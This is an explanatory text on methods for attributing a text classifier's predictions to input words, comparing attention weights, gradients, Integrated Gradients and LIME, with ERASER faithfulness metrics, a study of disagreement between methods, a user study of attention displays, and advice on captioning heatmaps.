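Bastings and Filippova suggest a simpler alternative to correcting attention weights or redesigning the classifier, which is to use existing methods for measuring word influence. They observe that researchers who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the explanation is usually meant for the model's developer. Gradients, relevance propagation and deleting words already serve that purpose. These methods typically take in the whole computation, from the embeddings to the output, while an attention weight records one step in the middle, after the encoder may have mixed information from different words.

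They also find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients. If gradients are good enough to be the standard, a developer could use them instead of attention.

### What attention still has in its favour

Attention weights take no extra computation, because the classifier already produces them. Bastings and Filippova argue that a gradient is still very fast to compute, since it takes one extra line of code and one backward pass. Leave-one-out takes more computation because it needs one run on the full text and one with each word removed, or 180 runs for an average IMDB review of 179 words.

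A better reason to keep the weights is that they show a real step of the computation and can be obtained without choosing a reference text or a way of deleting words. Someone who studies how a model works needs such numbers. Bastings and Filippova consider such study a legitimate goal and accept that attention may also help other users. They cite an experiment in which people finished a task faster with attention trained on human judgements than with untrained or random highlighting.

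Bastings and Filippova's argument establishes that a developer should measure the influence of the inputs, but not that any particular measure works, and they endorse no specific method. Basu and Chakraborty found that words selected by gradient can do worse than random ones.

Gradients can measure two different things. The length of the gradient at a position measures how sensitive the model's output is to a change there. Gradient × input, the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, estimates the effect of the word that is present. If the gradient is (3, 0) and the embedding is (0, 2), the length is 3 but the product is 0. A different word in that position might therefore matter a great deal, even though the present word has no estimated effect.

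Both can fail when a classifier is already certain, because its output then barely responds to small changes. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over $m$ steps between a reference input $b$, such as all zeros, and the real input $e$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_i} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - b)\right)$$

### How LIME scores words

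LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no gradients, so it works with any classifier that returns a probability. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure, which for a text has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words missing.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class in question.
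3. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the probability from which words are present.

The coefficients of the formula are the words' scores. In symbols, LIME looks for the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z) \left( f(z) - w \cdot z' \right)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $z$ is a copy, $z'$ lists its words as present (1) or absent (0), $D$ is its distance from the original text $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of words that may have a score, so that people can take in the result.

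Suppose a classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.2 for "not good", 0.9 for "good", 0.4 for "not" and 0.5 for an empty text. If all four texts count equally, the best additive fit is a constant of 0.65, minus 0.40 if "not" is present, plus 0.10 if "good" is present. The scores have the right signs, but the formula predicts 0.35 for "not good" instead of 0.2 and is also off by 0.15 on the other three texts, because a sum cannot express that "not" reverses "good". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point out that one can measure the error of the fit and show it to the user.

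Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation looked absurd, but it showed that the classifier had learned from the message headers.

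Since the copies are random, two runs of LIME can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook several sources of uncertainty in LIME. A developer can run it with several random seeds and report how much the scores vary.

### One small classifier, explained in three ways

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, work out what attention, gradients and LIME each give for the same model. Their classifier is a transformer with one layer, no residual connections and no feed-forward network. It computes its output from the CLS row of each head and averages the heads. With a single head, the output is

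$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t \, \theta \cdot v_t$$

where $v_t$ is the value vector at position $t$ and $\theta$ belongs to the output layer. A positive $f$ means the positive class.

The attention-based explanation is $\alpha_t$ itself. When the model has several heads, people take each word's average or largest weight across them, and the two methods can produce very different heatmaps.

The gradient with respect to the word's embedding is

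$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_V^\top \theta + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}} \; \theta \cdot \Big( v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s \Big) \, W_K^\top q$$

Here $q$ is the query at the CLS position, $d$ is its length, and $W_V$ and $W_K$ turn an embedding into a value and a key. The two terms correspond to the two sums in the product rule: a word changes the content that attention averages, and it changes the weights. Multiplying by the embedding gives the score for gradient × input:

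$$\alpha_t \, \theta \cdot v_t + \alpha_t s_t \left( \theta \cdot v_t - f \right)$$

where $s_t$ is the word's attention score before softmax.

The version of LIME that they analyse replaces missing words with an unknown-word token. For a word that occurs once in a long text, Lopardo and colleagues derive the approximation

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2} \left( \alpha_t \, \theta \cdot v_t - \alpha_t^{\mathrm{unk}} \, \theta \cdot v_t^{\mathrm{unk}} \right)$$

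The quantities marked "unk" are the weight and value at that position when every token in the text is the unknown-word token.

Take three words from a review of 100 words. Let $f$ be −0.2, and suppose the unknown-word token contributes nothing.

| Word | $\alpha_t$ | $s_t$ | $\theta \cdot v_t$ | Gradient × input | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| popular | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| the | 0.08 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
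| questionable | 0.06 | 1.0 | −4 | −0.47 | −0.36 |

In a heatmap of the attention weights, "popular" would be the darkest word and "questionable" the palest. Gradient × input and LIME both rank "questionable" first and show that it counted against the positive class. Both scores contain the product $\alpha_t \, \theta \cdot v_t$, so the attention weight $\alpha_t$ is one factor in each. The other factor, $\theta \cdot v_t$, supplies the sign and cancels the scores of words such as "the", whose values don't affect the output.

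Lopardo and colleagues show a similar result for a trained sentiment classifier. Every method marked the word "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and gradient × input showed that its effect was negative. Only the two attention-based versions ranked the word "popular" first.

The formulas also show why LIME and gradient × input can differ. Gradient × input includes a term for how a word shifts attention weight, which the approximation for LIME lacks. LIME depends instead on the replacement token, so if "questionable" contributed as much as the unknown-word token, its LIME score would be near zero. Lopardo and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to models with several layers, where errors in the approximation could accumulate.

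### Testing a ranking by removing and keeping words

A developer who has several rankings of the same words needs a way to compare them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations, define two scores. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that an explanation selects:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

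High comprehensiveness is good, as in the masking tests of corrected weights. Sufficiency measures how far the probability falls when only the selected words remain, so a low value is good.

Suppose a classifier gives "what a waste of time" a 0.90 probability of being negative. Removing "waste" lowers the probability to 0.60, so "waste" has a comprehensiveness of 0.30. Keeping only "waste" gives 0.85, so its sufficiency is 0.05. If removing "time" gives 0.88 and keeping only "time" gives 0.55, then "time" has a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.35. "Time" is the worse choice on both measures, because higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

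The scores can also conflict. In a review that contains both "awful" and "boring", either word alone may be enough for the classifier to predict the negative class. Selecting only "awful" then gives excellent sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because "boring" remains after "awful" is deleted.

For a method that gives every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and average the results. They also count the untouched text as a sixth case, with a fall of zero. For example, falls of 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 add up to 1.12, and dividing by six gives a comprehensiveness of 0.19.

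They tested attention, simple gradients and LIME on classifiers that pass BERT's outputs through an LSTM and then an attention layer. The datasets below include FEVER, where the task is to judge whether a source supports or refutes a claim, and MultiRC, which consists of questions about passages.

| Data | Comprehensiveness: attention | Gradients | LIME | Random | Sufficiency: attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
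|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

LIME does best in every comparison. On film reviews, attention identifies words that are nearly as sufficient as LIME's. On FEVER, attention is barely distinguishable from random scores, and on e-SNLI its top words are less sufficient than random ones. LIME has an advantage in these tests because it computes its scores by removing words, as the tests do. The tests also share a weakness with leave-one-out, since the probability may drop because the damaged text is odd.

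DeYoung and colleagues report that, on five of seven datasets, attention agreed better than LIME with the words people marked as evidence. LIME agreed better on the other two, FEVER and e-SNLI. On film reviews, attention scored 0.417 for agreement and LIME scored 0.280, but the words LIME picked had more effect on the classifier. A developer who chose the method that looked more sensible on those reviews would therefore have chosen the less faithful one.

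### When the measures disagree

Different measures of word influence often give different answers for the same text. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen these methods disagree, and most said they relied on the top 5 to 10 features rather than the full ranking.

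Krishna and colleagues therefore measure agreement on the top $k$ words. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts a common word only if both methods put it in the same position. If one method ranks "awful", "dull", "slow" as the top three and another ranks "dull", "slow", "awful", feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0.

They compared six methods on an LSTM that sorts AG News texts by topic, with $k$ set to 11, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. These low scores overstate the disagreement, because even a shift by one position destroys rank agreement. Random rankings of 44 words would score only about 0.02. Feature agreement between gradients and gradient × input reached 0.61, compared with 0.25 for two random selections. The full rankings of LIME had correlations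 of about 0.4 to 0.6 with those of the other methods, and the rankings of KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, had correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4.

When two methods disagree, at least one must be wrong only if they are trying to measure the same thing. In the review with "awful" and "boring", suppose the probability of the negative class is 0.95 with both words, 0.94 with either one alone and 0.50 with neither. Leave-one-out gives each word 0.01. The Shapley value gives each word 0.225, the average of its effect when it comes first (0.44) and when it comes second (0.01). Both answers are correct, because deleting one word would change almost nothing, while the two words together account for the decision.

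Neely and colleagues compared two approximations to Shapley values, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The τ between them was 0.70 on IMDB and 0.81 on SST-2 in the recurrent classifier, but only 0.11 and 0.04 in DistilBERT. If both methods used the same reference input, they were estimating the same quantity, so at least one of them must rank the words badly in DistilBERT. The comparison doesn't show which.

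Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are faithful, because two methods may share a flaw. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines whether methods favour certain positions or tokens regardless of the text, for instance by applying them to artificial sequences of commas and full stops. A developer can check for this by scoring meaningless texts and looking for positions that always rank highest. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different methods agree about them. Agreement produced by such training is weaker evidence of faithfulness than agreement that arises without it.

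When the measures contradict one another, as they did in DistilBERT, a developer has to test each one on the classifier they are using, but people rarely do. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, people were asked how they resolve such disagreements. In 86% of the responses, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted that they had no rule.

### What readers make of a display

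Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to sort research abstracts by article type, such as systematic review or randomised trial. Each expert labelled 200 abstracts with help from XLNet, a transformer whose average F1 on this task was 0.97. The experts saw the model's predicted class and probability and, in most conditions, a display of its last-layer attention weights, averaged over the heads.

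The study compared plain text with three ways of showing the weights: a coloured background, darker or lighter lettering, and the length of a bar under each word. After every abstract, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the probability had been.

The experts did not find the highlighting very helpful. Its average ratings were around 3 at best and mostly lower, while the probability scored above 4 for every type of article. For systematic reviews, they rated the coloured background higher than the bars (2.58 against 1.75), even though people can judge length more accurately than shade. They also reported less mental effort with the coloured background than with plain text (37.2 against 46.1 on a standard workload scale), but slightly more frustration (30.3 against 27.8). With bars, frustration rose to 49.4.

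All 1,000 ratings came from only five people, which is a small sample. The study also didn't include displays that highlighted words by gradient or at random, so the low ratings may reflect a dislike of highlighting in general. Carvallo and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the usual interface may explain the low frustration with plain text.

All three displays drew their weights from the same layer of the same model, so changing from bars to a coloured background could not make the explanation more faithful, but it still raised the ratings. Readers' approval therefore depends partly on the design of the page and on whether the dark words look like sensible evidence. Readers would probably have given the LIME display that picked out "Posting" a low rating, and a higher one to a heatmap that hid the word, even though the heatmap would have concealed the fault.

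### From the question to the caption

The choice of measure should follow from what someone wants to know.

| Question | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which word would change the decision if deleted? | Leave-one-out, with a count of decision flips | Misses words that can stand in for each other |
| Which words together does the decision depend on? | Comprehensiveness of a selection | Leaves a damaged text |
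| Which words are enough for the decision? | Sufficiency of a selection | Other words may be enough as well |
| Which words counted for or against the class? | LIME, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients, with signs | Depends on the method's settings |
| Which state did the last layer draw on? | Attention weights, together with the vectors they multiply, and state removal | Concerns states, which may mix several words |
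| Which words persuade a reader? | A study with readers | Does not test what the classifier used |

Most of these measures are easy to compute with existing software. For transformer classifiers, for example, the *Interpreto* library (2025) provides both gradient methods and methods that alter the text. The user loads the model, supplies a text and optionally a class, and plots the scores.

A display also needs a note on how the scores were computed. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method depends on assumptions, and they list five choices to report where they apply: what it means for a word to be absent, which reference the method compares the text with, the path between the two, how the method varies the text, and how it passes scores back through the network. For LIME, this means reporting the replacement token and the number of altered copies of the text, and for Integrated Gradients,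 the reference input.

A caption for an attention heatmap of a BERT classifier could read:

> Colour shows the last-layer attention weight from the CLS position to each token, averaged over 12 heads. The words shown received 10% of the total weight, and marker tokens received the rest. Each weight applies to a vector that may also contain information from other words. The colours do not show how much a word influenced the predicted class, or in which direction.

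If that is less than the reader needs, the remedy is a different measure. A leave-one-out display of the same review could carry this caption:

> Each word's colour shows how the probability of "negative" (0.90 for the full text) changes when the classifier runs without that word. Deleting a red word lowers the probability, and deleting a blue word raises it. Words that repeat the same evidence may all appear pale.
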